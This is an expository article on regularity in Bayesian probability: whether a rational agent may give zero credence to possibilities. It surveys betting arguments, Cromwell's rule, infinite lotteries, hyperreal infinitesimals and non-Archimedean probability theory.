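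De Canson's *Humble Epistemology* calls the existing arguments for regularity "notoriously unsatisfactory" and also defends a weaker norm, humility, meant to capture what is appealing about avoiding extreme credences. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that scientists do not encounter the infinite coin tosses and continuous spinners used as standard examples. For the cases they do encounter, he proposes choosing an ordinary real-valued probability function that is regular enough.

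### The argument from betting

Skyrms added a version of Shimony's point about betting, which Lewis did not use. An agent with credence 0 in something possible will consider some bets fair that, as Skyrms put it, "we can possibly lose" but "cannot possibly win". Easwaran sets out the argument in four steps.

1. A rational agent regards a bet on A as fair to buy or sell when its price is the agent's credence in A times the stake. It regards any lower price as favourable for buying and any higher price as favourable for selling.
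2. A rational agent never regards a bet as fair or favourable if, for all the agent is certain of, it might lose the bet but could not gain from it.
3. Someone who sells a $1 bet on A for $0 loses if A is true and gains nothing if A is false.
4. Therefore no rational agent gives credence 0 to a doxastically possible proposition.

*The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) shows that an agent can get into the same trouble without having credence 0 in anything. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that tomorrow will be rainy, credence 0.5 that it will be both rainy and hot, and no other credences. Any probability function that fits these credences gives probability 0 to a rainy day that isn't hot. The agent will sell for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and buy for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it is rainy and hot. It loses £10 if the day is rainy but not hot, and otherwise breaks even. The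 post proves that whenever no regular probability function fits an agent's credences, there is a set of bets the agent will accept that can lose money but can't make any.

Many philosophers doubt that credences commit an agent to bets in the way premise 1 describes. Easwaran does not rely on this objection, because the standard Dutch book argument for the probability axioms needs a similar premise, and he wants a reply that supporters of that argument can accept. He also does not argue that only accepting a guaranteed loss is irrational, because then a rational agent could accept a risk of loss with nothing to offset it.

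Instead, he keeps what premise 1 says about favourable prices and drops what it says about fair ones. An agent with credence 0 in A is then committed to selling the $1 bet for any positive price, such as one cent. But that sale offers a possible gain, since the agent makes a cent if A is false. When the price is exactly 0, the agent's credence does not determine whether to accept, and it can refuse because it might lose and could not win. The same reply applies to the bets on rain and heat. If the agent sells the first bet for £5.01 and buys the second for £4.99, it gains two pence on any day that isn't both rainy and cool.

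The standard Dutch book argument still works after this change. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, describes a bookmaker who trades in contracts that each pay a pound of gold. The bookmaker values a contract on the horse Stewball at one ounce, a contract on Molly at one ounce, and a contract on either horse's winning at four ounces. A customer can buy the two separate contracts, sell the bookmaker the combined one, and come out two ounces ahead whichever horse wins. If the bookmaker instead trades only at prices it considers favourable, selling the separate contracts for 1.1 ounces each and buying the combined one for 3.9, it still loses 1.7 ounces. When a loss is guaranteed, the prices can always be shifted slightly in the bookmaker's favour without eliminating the loss, but Skyrms's argument against zeros works only at exact prices.

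In the same paper, Skyrms argues that the danger from clever customers is only a dramatic device. The bookmaker's real mistake is to put two values on the same set of payoffs, two ounces when it considers the contracts separately and four when it considers them together. An agent with credence 0 in A instead gives the same value, 0, to a free bet on A and to no bet at all, which have different payoffs. Skyrms's conditions for coherence in that paper require only that a contract with a possible prize and no possible loss should not have a negative value. So if a zero credence is a mistake, it isn't the kind of inconsistency that makes Dutch books interesting.

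Easwaran argues that a defender of regularity who uses infinitesimals can't insist that every bet has an exactly fair price. If an agent's credence in A is infinitesimal, any positive amount of money is too much to pay for a $1 bet on A, and 0 is less than the bet is worth to the agent. Money comes only in real amounts, so no price is exactly fair unless the defender supposes infinitesimal prices as well.

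He also finds an independent reason to drop the claim about fair prices. Suppose an agent gives each point on the dartboard credence 0 and sells a $1 bet on each for nothing. The dart must land somewhere, so the agent is certain to lose a dollar. If bets at exactly fair prices count, and infinite collections of bets are allowed, this is a Dutch book against anyone who uses real numbers and treats all the points alike. If only favourable bets count, the seller must charge something for each bet. Since there are uncountably many points, the prices add up to infinity and the guaranteed loss disappears. The corresponding argument for countable additivity survives this change, because with a countable sequence of bets the agent can adjust the prices by smaller and smaller amounts that total less than the guaranteed loss.

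Tang objects to a different step in Shimony's original version of the argument. Shimony assumed that if a proposition could be false, someone who gives it credence 1 could lose a bet on it. But although I might not have existed, I can't bet on my own existence and lose. An agent can lose such a bet only if the proposition could be false while she has that credence and makes the bet. Tang concludes that if betting arguments support any rule about credence 1, they support his own rule rather than the one Shimony and Carnap drew from them.

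### A free prize

A zero credence can also seem to leave an agent with no reason to take a free chance at a prize. In Hájek's example, a dart lands at random on the line from 0 to 1, and you can choose either nothing or a free bet that pays a million dollars if the dart hits exactly 1/2. The probability of hitting 1/2 is 0, so the bet has an expected utility of 0, the same as nothing. But the bet is better if the dart hits 1/2 and no worse if it doesn't, so by the principle of dominance you should take it. Hájek agrees, and thinks the case is a counterexample to expected utility theory as people usually understand it.

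Someone who favours regularity can make the two principles agree by giving the dart an infinitesimal probability ε of hitting 1/2. The prize then has an expected utility of a million times ε, which is greater than 0. Hájek instead argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) that the logical and metaphysical versions of regularity themselves conflict with the Bayesian theory of rational action.

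Easwaran's answer to the betting argument also covers this case. He holds that higher expected utility is sufficient but not necessary for preferring one option to another. When two options have the same expected utility, the agent can look at Ω. It contains a possibility where the dart hits 1/2, so the agent can see that one option might bring a gain and cannot bring a loss. He notes that decision theorists already need more than expected utility for other problems, such as bets with infinitely many outcomes whose expected value is infinite or undefined.

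The two approaches lead to the same behaviour where money is concerned. Both agents take the prize if it is free, but neither would pay a cent for it, since a million times an infinitesimal is still less than a cent. The example shows that an agent needs something beyond real-valued expected utility, but it gives no reason to change the credences rather than the decision rule.

Still, dominance does not settle every tie. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives an example about degrees of confidence that carries over to prizes. Suppose one ticket wins if the dart lands from 0.1 to 0.2, and another wins if it lands from 0.8 to 0.9, endpoints included. The intervals have the same length, so the tickets seem equally good. If the point 0.2 is then removed from the first ticket, dominance makes that ticket worse than it was, so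 it should also be worse than the second. But the altered ticket and the second have the same expected utility, and neither dominates the other, because each wins in some cases where the other loses. The agent has to compare both with the original first ticket to conclude that the altered one is worse. Thong concludes that the rules de Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran have offered for ranking such propositions are incomplete at best, though he leaves open that a better rule might succeed with real-valued credences.

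Regularity may also take a form that concerns rankings of confidence rather than numerical probabilities. DiBella (2022), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, argues for a weak version, on which a rational agent is more confident in anything possible than in anything impossible. Such an agent could give credence 0 to both the dart's hitting 1/2 and a contradiction, yet be more confident in the first.

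## Giving possibilities positive real probabilities, and where this fails

The simplest way to avoid permanent zeros is to give every hypothesis a positive real credence. This always works with finitely many hypotheses, because the agent can assign them any positive weights and divide each weight by the total. Weights of 1, 2 and 5, for example, give credences of 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8. If Ω is finite and every possibility in it has positive credence, then every non-empty proposition does too, so the ratio formula gives an update on anything the agent could learn.

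### Cromwell's rule

Statisticians call this advice Cromwell's rule, a name suggested by the English statistician Dennis Lindley. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) objected to permanent zeros, as Lewis and Skyrms did the same year. He proposed that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should have probability zero. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be ...", as quoted in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from Cambridge's Statistical Laboratory.

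Lindley exempted matters of logic. Once a calculation has settled the millionth digit of π, the other nine digits may have probability zero. Lindley's *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000) gives a more exact version, in which the probability of A given B is 1 only if A follows logically from B. This fits well with conditionalisation, because an agent whose total evidence is B may be certain of B and what it entails, but of nothing else.

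The exact version is too strong for a quantity that varies continuously, such as the width of a desk. An agent who spreads its credence smoothly over the possible widths gives probability 1 to the claim that the desk is not exactly 4 feet wide, though that claim isn't a truth of logic. For such quantities, Lindley's 1980 paper requires only that the probability density be nowhere zero. The probability of an interval is the area under the density curve over that interval, so every interval of widths gets a positive probability. Each exact width still gets 0, which this form of Cromwell's rule allows but regularity forbids.

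### A list that never ends

A set is countable if one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the numbering never ends. Equal positive weights on an infinite list can't add up to 1, but the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all positive and do. The 20th hypothesis starts at 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million. If the agent learns something a million times more likely on that hypothesis than on each of its rivals, its credence in the hypothesis rises to about 0.49. Twenty heads in a row gave the two-headed coin roughly that much support, so a place far down the list needn't be a serious handicap.

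Lindley gives the example of a scientist who is certain that a sequence of zeros and ones behaves like tosses of a fair coin. Even after seeing 100 zeros, the scientist will give the next symbol a probability of 1/2 of being a 1. If the scientist instead treats the chance of a 1 as unknown, with a density that is nowhere zero, the predictions will follow the proportion of 1s so far. But if the sequence keeps alternating 0, 1, 0, 1, that proportion stays close to 1/2, and the scientist never detects the pattern. A model in which each symbol's chances depend on the previous symbol would detect it, but would miss the pattern in 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, which requires looking back two places. Lindley notes that each model in the series gives zero density to possibilities that the next one allows.

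An agent can include the whole series of models by giving 1/2 to the one in which a symbol's chances don't depend on earlier symbols, 1/4 to the one in which they depend on the previous symbol, 1/8 to the one in which they depend on the previous two, and so on. Suppose the agent spreads its credence evenly over the possible values of the unknown chances within each model, and treats the first symbol as equally likely to be 0 or 1. A sequence of 20 alternating symbols starting with 0 then has a probability of about one in 3.9 million on the first model and one in 220 on the second. Seeing this sequence shifts the odds from 2 to 1 in favour of the first model to about 8,800 to 1 in favour of the second.

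The drawback is that the agent has to favour some hypotheses over others before it has any evidence. It can favour them less strongly by using weights that fall more slowly. The weights 1/(1 × 2), 1/(2 × 3), 1/(3 × 4) and so on also add up to 1, and the 20th hypothesis gets 1/420. The millionth gets about one in a trillion, whereas under halving it would get a number with more than 300,000 zeros after the decimal point. But any weights on an infinite list must shrink towards 0, so someone still has to decide which hypotheses go near the top.

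### Why only countably many can be positive

Some sets of possibilities, of which the points on a line are the standard example, are too large for any list, even an infinite one. No probability function can give every possibility in such a set a positive real probability, whether the probabilities are equal or unequal. Hájek gives the proof in his 2003 paper.

1. Take any collection of mutually exclusive propositions and any whole number n. At most n of them can have probability 1/n or more, because n + 1 of them would have a total probability of at least (n + 1)/n, which is greater than 1.
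2. Every positive real number is at least 1/n for some n. So every proposition in the collection with a positive probability has a probability of at least 1, or at least 1/2, or at least 1/3, and so on.
3. List the propositions with probability at least 1, then any new ones with at least 1/2, then any new ones with at least 1/3, and so on. Each step adds only finitely many, so the list reaches every proposition with a positive probability.
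4. Therefore at most countably many propositions in the collection have positive probability.

The proof uses only the addition rule for finitely many propositions, so giving up countable additivity doesn't help. Hájek also argues that there really are uncountably many mutually exclusive propositions. For each future time t, for instance, there is the proposition that a particular radium atom decays at exactly t. Any real-valued probability function must give uncountably many of these propositions probability 0 or no probability at all.

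The first step of the proof also limits how many hypotheses can start with a useful probability. At most a million mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a prior of one in a million or more. For any positive threshold, all but finitely many hypotheses on an infinite list start below it. This includes the threshold below which, as Pruss argued, a lifetime's evidence could not make a hypothesis credible.

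Hájek also considers letting credences be vague, so that a set of probability functions represents the agent instead of a single function. For every point on a line, the set could include at least one function that gives the point a positive probability. But if the agent updates by conditionalising each function separately, the functions that gave the point 0 will still give it 0 after any evidence to which they gave positive probability. Strong evidence for the point would then leave the agent with credences in it ranging from 0 to nearly 1, which is not the result we want.

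### A fair lottery on the natural numbers

Even when a set of possibilities is countable, an agent who has to treat them all alike may be unable to give each one a positive real probability. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for each natural number, and every ticket has the same probability c of winning. As with the points on the dartboard, c can't be a positive real number, because the first n tickets would have a total probability of n × c, which is more than 1 once n is greater than 1/c.

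Setting c to 0 satisfies finite additivity but violates countable additivity, because the tickets' probabilities then add up to 0 even though some ticket is certain to win. De Finetti kept the lottery and gave up countable additivity because, as Howson explains in *Beyond finite additivity* (2024), he thought an axiom of probability should not rule out an even distribution over the tickets.

Giving up countable additivity has odd consequences. Lindley illustrates one by asking how probable it is that the winning number is even. Divide the tickets into groups of three, each with two odd numbers and one even: 1, 3 and 2, then 5, 7 and 4, then 9, 11 and 6, and so on. Whichever group contains the winner, the probability of an even number seems to be 1/3. But one can also divide all the tickets into groups with two even numbers and one odd, starting with 2, 4 and 1, and then it seems to be 2/3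 in every group. An agent who expects to have the same credence whichever group it learns about should presumably have that credence already, and here that would mean having both 1/3 and 2/3. (Each group has probability 0, so these conditional probabilities can't come from the ratio formula.)

Lindley concludes that the mistake is the idea of complete ignorance about a number. Once you know what the number measures, he says, you know something about it, and your probabilities for its possible values can be unequal and add up to 1. This is good advice for most real quantities. One can also come close to fairness, for example by dividing a probability of 0.999 equally among the first million tickets and giving the rest 0.0005, 0.00025 and so on. But Lindley's advice doesn't help an agent that has been told the lottery is fair and believes it. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* gives another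 reason to doubt that a realistic agent could adopt de Finetti's solution. It argues that agents with bounded resources cannot have credences that are only finitely additive, because no computable probability function of that kind exists on the spaces it considers.

DiBella argues in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* that the lottery and the dart are either both coherent or both incoherent if we compare propositions by how probable they are without using numbers. If so, the countable additivity of an even distribution over a line would not justify accepting the dart while rejecting the lottery. He uses a counterpart of countable additivity: if each proposition in an infinite sequence entails the next, and B is at least as probable as every one of them, then B is at least as probable as the proposition that at least one of them is true.

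One short argument of this kind begins with infinitely many numbered points on the board. Let B be the proposition that the dart hits an even-numbered point. For any n, B is at least as probable as the dart's hitting one of the first n points, since we can match those with n even-numbered points. By the principle, B is then at least as probable as the dart's hitting some numbered point. Including the odd-numbered points therefore adds no probability, so hitting one of them is no more probable than a contradiction. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to give up either the principle or the assumption that the dart is fair.

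### Three propositions below every positive number

Easwaran gives three examples of minuscule propositions. An agent can't rule these propositions out, but its credence in each must be below 1/n for every positive whole number n.

If an agent's credence that a dart will land in a given region of a square board is proportional to the region's area, the agent cannot give positive real probability to its landing on the vertical line that exactly bisects the board. A strip around the line that is 1/n as wide as the board has probability 1/n. The line is part of every such strip, so its probability is at most 1/n for every n, and no positive real number is that small.

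Another possibility is that a fair coin, tossed forever, lands heads every time. That can't be more probable than heads on the first n tosses, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, however large n is.

Easwaran's more realistic example is the hypothesis that a physical constant has a particular exact value. He begins with the speed of light, but since its value in metres per second is now set by definition, he suggests using the fine-structure constant or the exponent in a law of gravitation instead. Measurements leave a range of values open. For any n, he says, an agent could divide this range into n intervals that it considers about equally likely to contain the true value. Its credence in any exact value can then be at most about 1/n.

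Easwaran argues that anyone who denies that there are minuscule propositions must hold either that no rational agent could even regard an infinitely fine dart or an endless series of coin tosses as possible, or that no rational agent has credences about them. Both claims seem too strong. It is not enough to reply that nobody actually throws such darts or tosses a coin forever.

But all three examples depend on what else the agent believes. An endless run of heads has a minuscule probability for someone certain that the coin is fair, but the agent who gave one in a million to "always heads" must give the endless run at least that much. The argument about the constant assumes that the agent doesn't favour any exact value in advance. Easwaran cites Patrick Maher's claim that this was Cavendish's attitude to the exponent in the law of electrostatic attraction. If Cavendish had instead given a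 credence of 0.3 to the exponent's being exactly 2, the interval containing 2 would have had a probability of at least 0.3, so he couldn't have divided the range into ten equally likely intervals.

### Protecting what one can describe

Pruss (2019), in *A tweak to regularity*, considers laws of gravity on which the force between two masses is proportional to 1/rᵖ, where r is the distance between them. Newton's law sets p at exactly 2, and it was once rational to believe this. But no instrument could distinguish 2 from an exponent within 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of it. There are uncountably many such exponents, so most of them must have had a prior probability of 0. If 2 had also had a prior of 0, no measurement could have raised its probability. Pruss concludes that 2 must have had a positive prior, which most of these nearby exponents lacked.

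Suppose an agent gives an exponent of exactly 2 a prior probability of one in a million and spreads the rest evenly over exponents from 1 to 3. Observations then show that the exponent lies within 10⁻⁷ of 2. This result was certain if the exponent is exactly 2, and had a probability of 10⁻⁷ under the even spread, so the agent's credence in exactly 2 rises to about 0.91. The agent could also have come to reject 2. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed altering the exponent by roughly 10⁻⁷ to explain the motion of Mercury. Observations precise enough to exclude 2 would have shifted all the agent's credence to other exponents.

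For cases like this, Pruss proposed in 2021 that we keep classical probability and choose a probability function that is regular enough. He uses what we can express in language to decide which possibilities need protection. A language with a finite alphabet has only countably many sentences, so it can describe only countably many events. Gaifman and Snir had already assigned probabilities to the sentences of a language in 1982, reasoning that we always describe events in some language.

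Pruss (2019), in *Regularity*, proves that an ordinary countably additive probability function can make all these events positive at once. We can number the non-empty events that the language can describe, choose one point in each, and give the chosen points the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, adding the weights together if a point is chosen more than once. The probability of any event is the total weight of the chosen points in it. Every non-empty describable event contains a chosen point, so its probability is positive, even if Ω is uncountable.

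A function built this way gives probability 1 to the truth lying at one of the chosen points, which would be unreasonable in a case like gravity. An agent can avoid this by giving those points only a small share of its credence and spreading the rest evenly over the range, as in the example with the exponent. Every describable event still has positive probability, and the probabilities of intervals stay close to what they would be if all the credence were spread evenly.

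The favouritism in this method is extreme. Pruss (2022), in *Simplicity and gravity*, points out that even if the true exponent in the law of gravity is 2, measurement error will almost certainly make the best-fitting value slightly different. A whole range of exponents will then fit the data better than 2. We still think the true exponent is more likely to be 2 than to lie anywhere in that range, so we must consider 2 infinitely more likely than most of the numbers in it. Favouring 2 has some justification for gravity, since an influence that spreads out evenly through space weakens with the square of the distance. But this does little to justify favouring 2.7 or e, which the method also protects.

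It is also hard to say exactly what a language can describe. Pruss first conjectured that the exponents with positive prior probability are the real numbers that one can define in the language of mathematics. He soon noticed two problems. Standard set theory cannot define its own notion of definability without contradiction, and a definable set might have countably many members, none of them definable. His conjecture would give each member probability 0, so by countable additivity the set would also have probability 0, although we can describe it. The construction with chosen points avoids the second problem because it puts weight on some point in the set whether or not anyone can define that point. The 2021 paper considers addressing the first by limiting the complexity of the formulas that count. An agent could also use a more limited language, such as one for numbers that it can specify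 by ordinary arithmetic and algebra.

Most exact exponents still have probability zero. If the true exponent isn't a chosen point and the agent's language cannot specify it, the agent will never give it positive credence. The agent can still give positive probability to every interval around it, and to the proposition that the exponent is a number nobody can define. Increasingly precise measurements can then let the agent estimate the exponent as closely as it likes. This agent hardly seems stubborn, because it fails to believe only something that no finite set of measurements could single out and that its language cannot state. A hypothesis that needs new vocabulary is more worrying, because scientists do introduce new terms, and such a hypothesis was never on the agent's list.

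The method also doesn't suit the dart. Giving extra weight to the points we can describe would make the exact centre line more probable than a nearby line with no simple description, and someone who believes the throw is uniform has no reason to think it is. Pruss can reply that perfectly uniform throws don't come up in science. But an agent who takes one seriously has to choose between treating all the lines alike and giving each a positive real probability. Lewis and Skyrms turned to infinitesimals because they wanted both.

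## Giving possibilities infinitesimal probabilities

Suppose the dart has the same infinitesimal probability ε of landing on each vertical line of the board. Every line then has positive probability, and any n lines have a total probability of nε, which is infinitesimal however large n is. The proof that only countably many possibilities can have positive probability doesn't apply here, because it relied on every positive probability being at least 1/n for some n, and an infinitesimal is smaller than 1/n for every n.

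Infinitesimals also let Lewis keep the ratio formula. He held that many propositions must have infinitesimal credences, so a conditional credence would often be "a quotient of infinitesimals". If an agent gives infinitesimal credence ε to the dart hitting the exact centre and ε to it hitting one other point, its credence that the dart hits the centre, given that it hits one of the two, is ε/2ε = 1/2. With real-valued credences, the formula gives 0/0.

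Infinitesimal probabilities only work if one can add, multiply and divide infinitesimals like other numbers. Lewis and Skyrms relied on Abraham Robinson, who had shown in the 1960s that such numbers exist, and on a 1969 paper in which Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used them as probabilities. Easwaran points out that neither philosopher went into the mathematical details, and some of the later objections depend on those details.

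### The hyperreal numbers

Robinson's numbers, the hyperreals, come from a theorem of logic about first-order sentences. In such a sentence, we can say that something is true of all numbers or of some number, but not of all sets of numbers. Easwaran outlines the proof.

1. Take a first-order language with a name for every real number, and collect all its true sentences about the reals. They include "2 < 5" and "every number except 0 has a reciprocal".
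2. Add a new name, c, with the sentence "c > 0" and, for every positive real number k, the sentence "c < k".
3. Any finite selection from this enlarged collection is true of the ordinary reals if we choose c suitably. The selection mentions only finitely many positive reals, so c can be a number smaller than all of them.
4. The compactness theorem says that if every finite part of a collection of first-order sentences has a model, meaning a structure in which its sentences are true, then the whole collection has one. So there is a structure in which all the sentences are true at once.

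In that structure c is an infinitesimal, and so are 2c, c/5 and c², while 1/c is larger than every ordinary number. The order of addition still doesn't matter, and multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number still preserves it. This is enough for the basic probability axioms and the ratio formula.

If every possibility has a positive hyperreal probability, conditionalising never gives credence 0 to anything compatible with the evidence, because one positive hyperreal divided by another is positive. Carnap's unfinished theory of infinitesimals, which Easwaran describes in an appendix, would not have guaranteed this, because it made an infinitesimal divided by an infinitely larger one equal 0. An agent who learned something with infinitesimal probability could then have ended up with credence 0 in a proposition that the evidence left open.

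Every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, but this doesn't carry over to the hyperreals. The sequence ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on has upper bounds among the hyperreals but no least one. If u is an upper bound, then so is u − ε, because (n + 1)ε ≤ u implies nε ≤ u − ε. In a lottery on the natural numbers where each ticket has probability ε, the terms of this sequence are the probabilities that the winner is among the first one, two or three tickets, and so on. Countable additivity would make the probability that some ticket wins the least upper bound of this sequence, which doesn't exist. Anyone who uses infinitesimals here needs another way to add up infinitely many probabilities.

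### Internal and external sets

To include sets in the construction, one can start with a first-order theory whose objects include both numbers and sets. The compactness theorem then gives a model that contains infinitesimals and has its own objects that serve as sets. Some collections of the model's numbers don't correspond to any of these objects. Those collections are called external, and the others are called internal sets. A theorem about all sets of real numbers becomes a theorem about all internal sets of hyperreals, but it may be false of external ones.

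The ordinary natural numbers are an external set. By the principle of induction, a set that contains 1, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, contains every natural number. In the model, "every natural number" includes infinitely large whole numbers, such as the first one above 1/c. The set of ordinary natural numbers meets both conditions but leaves out the infinitely large ones. If it were internal, induction would fail in the model. Wenmackers also lists the set of all infinitesimals, and the function that rounds each finite hyperreal to the nearest real number, as external.

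By contrast, the set {1, 2, 3, …, N} is internal even if N is infinitely large. Mathematicians call such a set hyperfinite, because within the model it behaves like a finite set with N members. In a fair lottery on this set, each ticket has probability 1/N, and the rules for finite lotteries carry over. Edward Nelson built a theory of probability on hyperfinite sets in 1987, but Wenmackers notes that it gives no probabilities to ordinary infinite sets, such as the natural numbers. Bottazzi and Katz don't consider this a great loss, since an endless sequence of tosses numbered 1, 2, 3, … is itself only one mathematical model of a vast number of tosses. But Lewis required a positive credence in every possible proposition, including propositions about ordinary infinite sets.

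### Counting the points on a line

Bernstein and Wattenberg considered a dart thrown at the interval from 0 to 1. In a passage that Wenmackers quotes, they say that giving a point probability zero violates the feeling that "after all, there is some chance of hitting the point". As Easwaran describes it, they divide the hyperreal interval into N parts, for some infinitely large N, and use the division to measure ordinary sets of points. They aim to find probabilities by counting, as one would for a finite set.

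The set of points to count has to include every ordinary number from 0 to 1 and still be evenly spread. The dividing points 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on are evenly spread, and they include every ordinary fraction between 0 and 1 if every ordinary whole number divides N. But they leave out irrational numbers such as 1/√2, which no ratio of whole numbers equals, even if the whole numbers are infinitely large. Every irrational number would therefore get probability 0. One way to include them is to put the same pattern of K points in each of the N parts, with enough points in the pattern that every ordinary number from 0 to 1 appears somewhere. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2011), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, use patterns of this kind for a lottery on the real numbers.

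The probability of a set is then the number of counted points in it divided by the total, N × K. (For an infinite set, such as the interval from 0 to 1/2, we first add the hyperreals that satisfy the same description.) A single ordinary point has probability 1/(N × K), which is infinitesimal but not 0, and two points have twice that. An interval of length L contains about L × N of the parts, give or take the two at its ends, so its probability is infinitely close to L, which is its probability under the usual uniform distribution.

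Pruss (2012) reports in *Why infinitesimals are too small to help with infinite lotteries* that Bernstein and Wattenberg proved there is a finitely additive measure that gives a value to every subset of the interval and an infinitesimal probability to each point. A set's value also stays almost the same when the set slides along the interval, with whatever passes one end reappearing at the other. The usual measure of length stays exactly the same when a set slides, but it gives every point 0 and gives some sets no value. *On the nonstandard representation of measures* (1972) shows that the method can also recover many other measures, by counting over a hyperfinite set and rounding.

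### Non-Archimedean probability

Bernstein and Wattenberg solved one problem without offering a general theory. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers later developed one, which they call non-Archimedean probability. A number system is Archimedean if adding any positive number to itself enough times takes you past any other number, which is true of the reals but not of the hyperreals. In a 2018 philosophical companion paper, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers set four aims for the theory, none of which Kolmogorov's axioms guarantee.

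- **Regularity:** every non-empty set of possibilities has a positive probability.
- **Totality:** every set of possibilities has a probability.
- **Perfect additivity:** the probability that one of several mutually exclusive propositions is true is the sum of their probabilities, even if there are uncountably many of them.
- **Weak Laplacianism:** the theory allows a uniform distribution over a set of any size, as well as many unequal distributions. It doesn't tell anyone to adopt a uniform one.

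The theory has five axioms. In outline, they are:

1. Every subset of Ω has a probability, which belongs to a number system that contains the reals and obeys the usual rules of arithmetic and order.
2. The empty set has probability 0, and every other subset has a positive probability.
3. P(Ω) = 1.
4. If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
5. For any non-empty finite set F of possibilities, P(A|F) is a real number, and P(A) is the limit of P(A|F) as F grows to take in all of Ω.

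The last axiom uses an unusual kind of limit. In the fair lottery on the natural numbers, consider the first n tickets. The probability that ticket 7 wins, given that the winner is among them, is 0 until n reaches 7 and 1/n from then on. The ordinary limit of these values is 0. The new theory treats the whole sequence of values as a single number, and counts two sequences as the same number if they agree at "almost all" stages n. An ultrafilter defines "almost all" by classifying every set of stages as either large or small. It classifies every finite set as small, so the six zeros at the start of ticket 7's sequence make no difference. Every ticket therefore has the same probability, 1/α, where α is the infinitely large number that corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on.

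Among the first n tickets, the share with even numbers is exactly 1/2 when n is even, and 1/2 − 1/(2n) when n is odd. The probability of an even winner is therefore 1/2 if the ultrafilter classifies the even stages as large, and 1/2 − 1/(2α) if it classifies the odd stages as large. The axioms allow either. Benci and colleagues show that using only the factorial stages (1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on) settles the choice. For any k, all but finitely many of these numbers are multiples of k, so the probability that the winning number is a multiple of k is exactly 1/k.

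| Event | Probability | Nearest real number |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 7 wins | 1/α | 0 |
| One of the first million tickets wins | 1,000,000/α | 0 |
| The winning number is a multiple of 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Some ticket other than 7 wins | 1 − 1/α | 1 |

The right-hand column follows de Finetti's approach to the lottery, which uses real-valued probabilities that are only finitely additive. Benci and colleagues regard his approach as equally valid, though they prefer their own.

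Perfect additivity holds because the theory adds probabilities at each finite stage and then takes the new kind of limit. At stage n, the first n tickets have probability 1/n each and the rest have 0, so the total is always 1. The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1 in ordinary mathematics, but their total at stage n is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so in this theory they add up to 1 − 1/2^α. To use them as probabilities, one has to increase each by an infinitesimal amount.

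The theory also gives values to the conditional probabilities in Lindley's lottery puzzle. Given that the winner is 1, 3 or 2, the probability that it is even is (1/α)/(3/α) = 1/3, and the same is true for every other group of two odd numbers and one even. But the unconditional probability of an even winner is 1/2, so an agent can still be sure that learning the winner's group will lower its credence in an even winner to 1/3, which is what Lindley found odd.

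The requirement that P(A|F) be real also prevents any single possibility from being infinitely more probable than another, because if F contains just two possibilities, their probabilities must stand in a real ratio. Suppose an agent gives 0.3 to the exponent in a law of nature being exactly 2, and wants to give each other exponent an infinitesimal probability. The theory rules this out if each exponent is a single possibility in Ω. The agent would first have to divide "exactly 2" into infinitely many finer possibilities. If Ω is finite, every probability is a real number. So the theory suits lotteries, darts and endless coin tosses better than it suits a scientist who wants to treat one hypothesis on a short list as infinitely less probable than the rest.

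### Updating an infinitesimal credence

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers argue that infinitesimals let an agent learn from evidence that was infinitely improbable. Someone whose ticket wins an infinite lottery will want to update on the win, but cannot if it had probability 0. If it had the infinitesimal probability 1/α, the ratio formula gives it a new probability of (1/α)/(1/α) = 1.

How improbable the evidence was matters a great deal, though. Suppose an agent is almost certain that a lottery on the natural numbers is fair, with an infinitesimal probability e for each ticket. The agent also gives credence e to the hypothesis that the draw is rigged so that ticket 7, which belongs to the organiser's brother, wins.

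The agent first learns that the winning number ends in 007 (writing 7 as 007). This was certain if the draw was rigged and had probability 0.001 otherwise. The new credence in rigging is

e / (e + 0.001 × (1 − e)) ≈ 1000e.

The evidence has multiplied the agent's credence by about a thousand, but it is still smaller than every positive real number. Learning the last 100 digits would multiply it by about 10¹⁰⁰, and it would still be infinitesimal.

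Now suppose the agent learns instead that ticket 7 won. This was certain if the draw was rigged and had probability e otherwise. The new credence is

e / (e + e × (1 − e)) = 1 / (2 − e) ≈ 1/2.

A hypothesis whose initial probability was below every positive real number is now about as likely as not. The final result would be the same if the agent learned the last three digits first. Given those digits, the probability that the winner of a fair draw is exactly 7 is about 1000e, so the second piece of evidence still has an infinitesimal probability.

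The difference arises because evidence B can multiply a credence by at most 1/P(B). This limit is an ordinary number for the last three digits and infinitely large for the full result. Even infinitely improbable evidence may still leave a credence infinitesimal. If the credence in rigging had started at e², which is infinitely smaller than e, learning that ticket 7 won would have raised it only to about e.

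The two updates illustrate Easwaran's reply to Lewis and Skyrms. He argues that a hypothesis with infinitesimal probability can gain high credence only from evidence that also had infinitesimal probability, so their complaint about stubbornness applies to infinitesimals as well as to 0. He adds that they could avoid this only by giving up conditionalisation or one of the basic laws of probability, but their complaint depends on conditionalisation and those laws.

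How much this matters in practice depends on what the agent can observe. Evidence can be minuscule without being infinitely precise. In the lottery, learning only that the winning number has a single digit is minuscule evidence, because just nine tickets fit it. It raises the credence in rigging from e to about 1/10. Any agent who learns the winning number is certain to learn something minuscule. But the agent watching the coin never does, so an infinitesimal credence in "always heads" stayed infinitesimal after every finite run.

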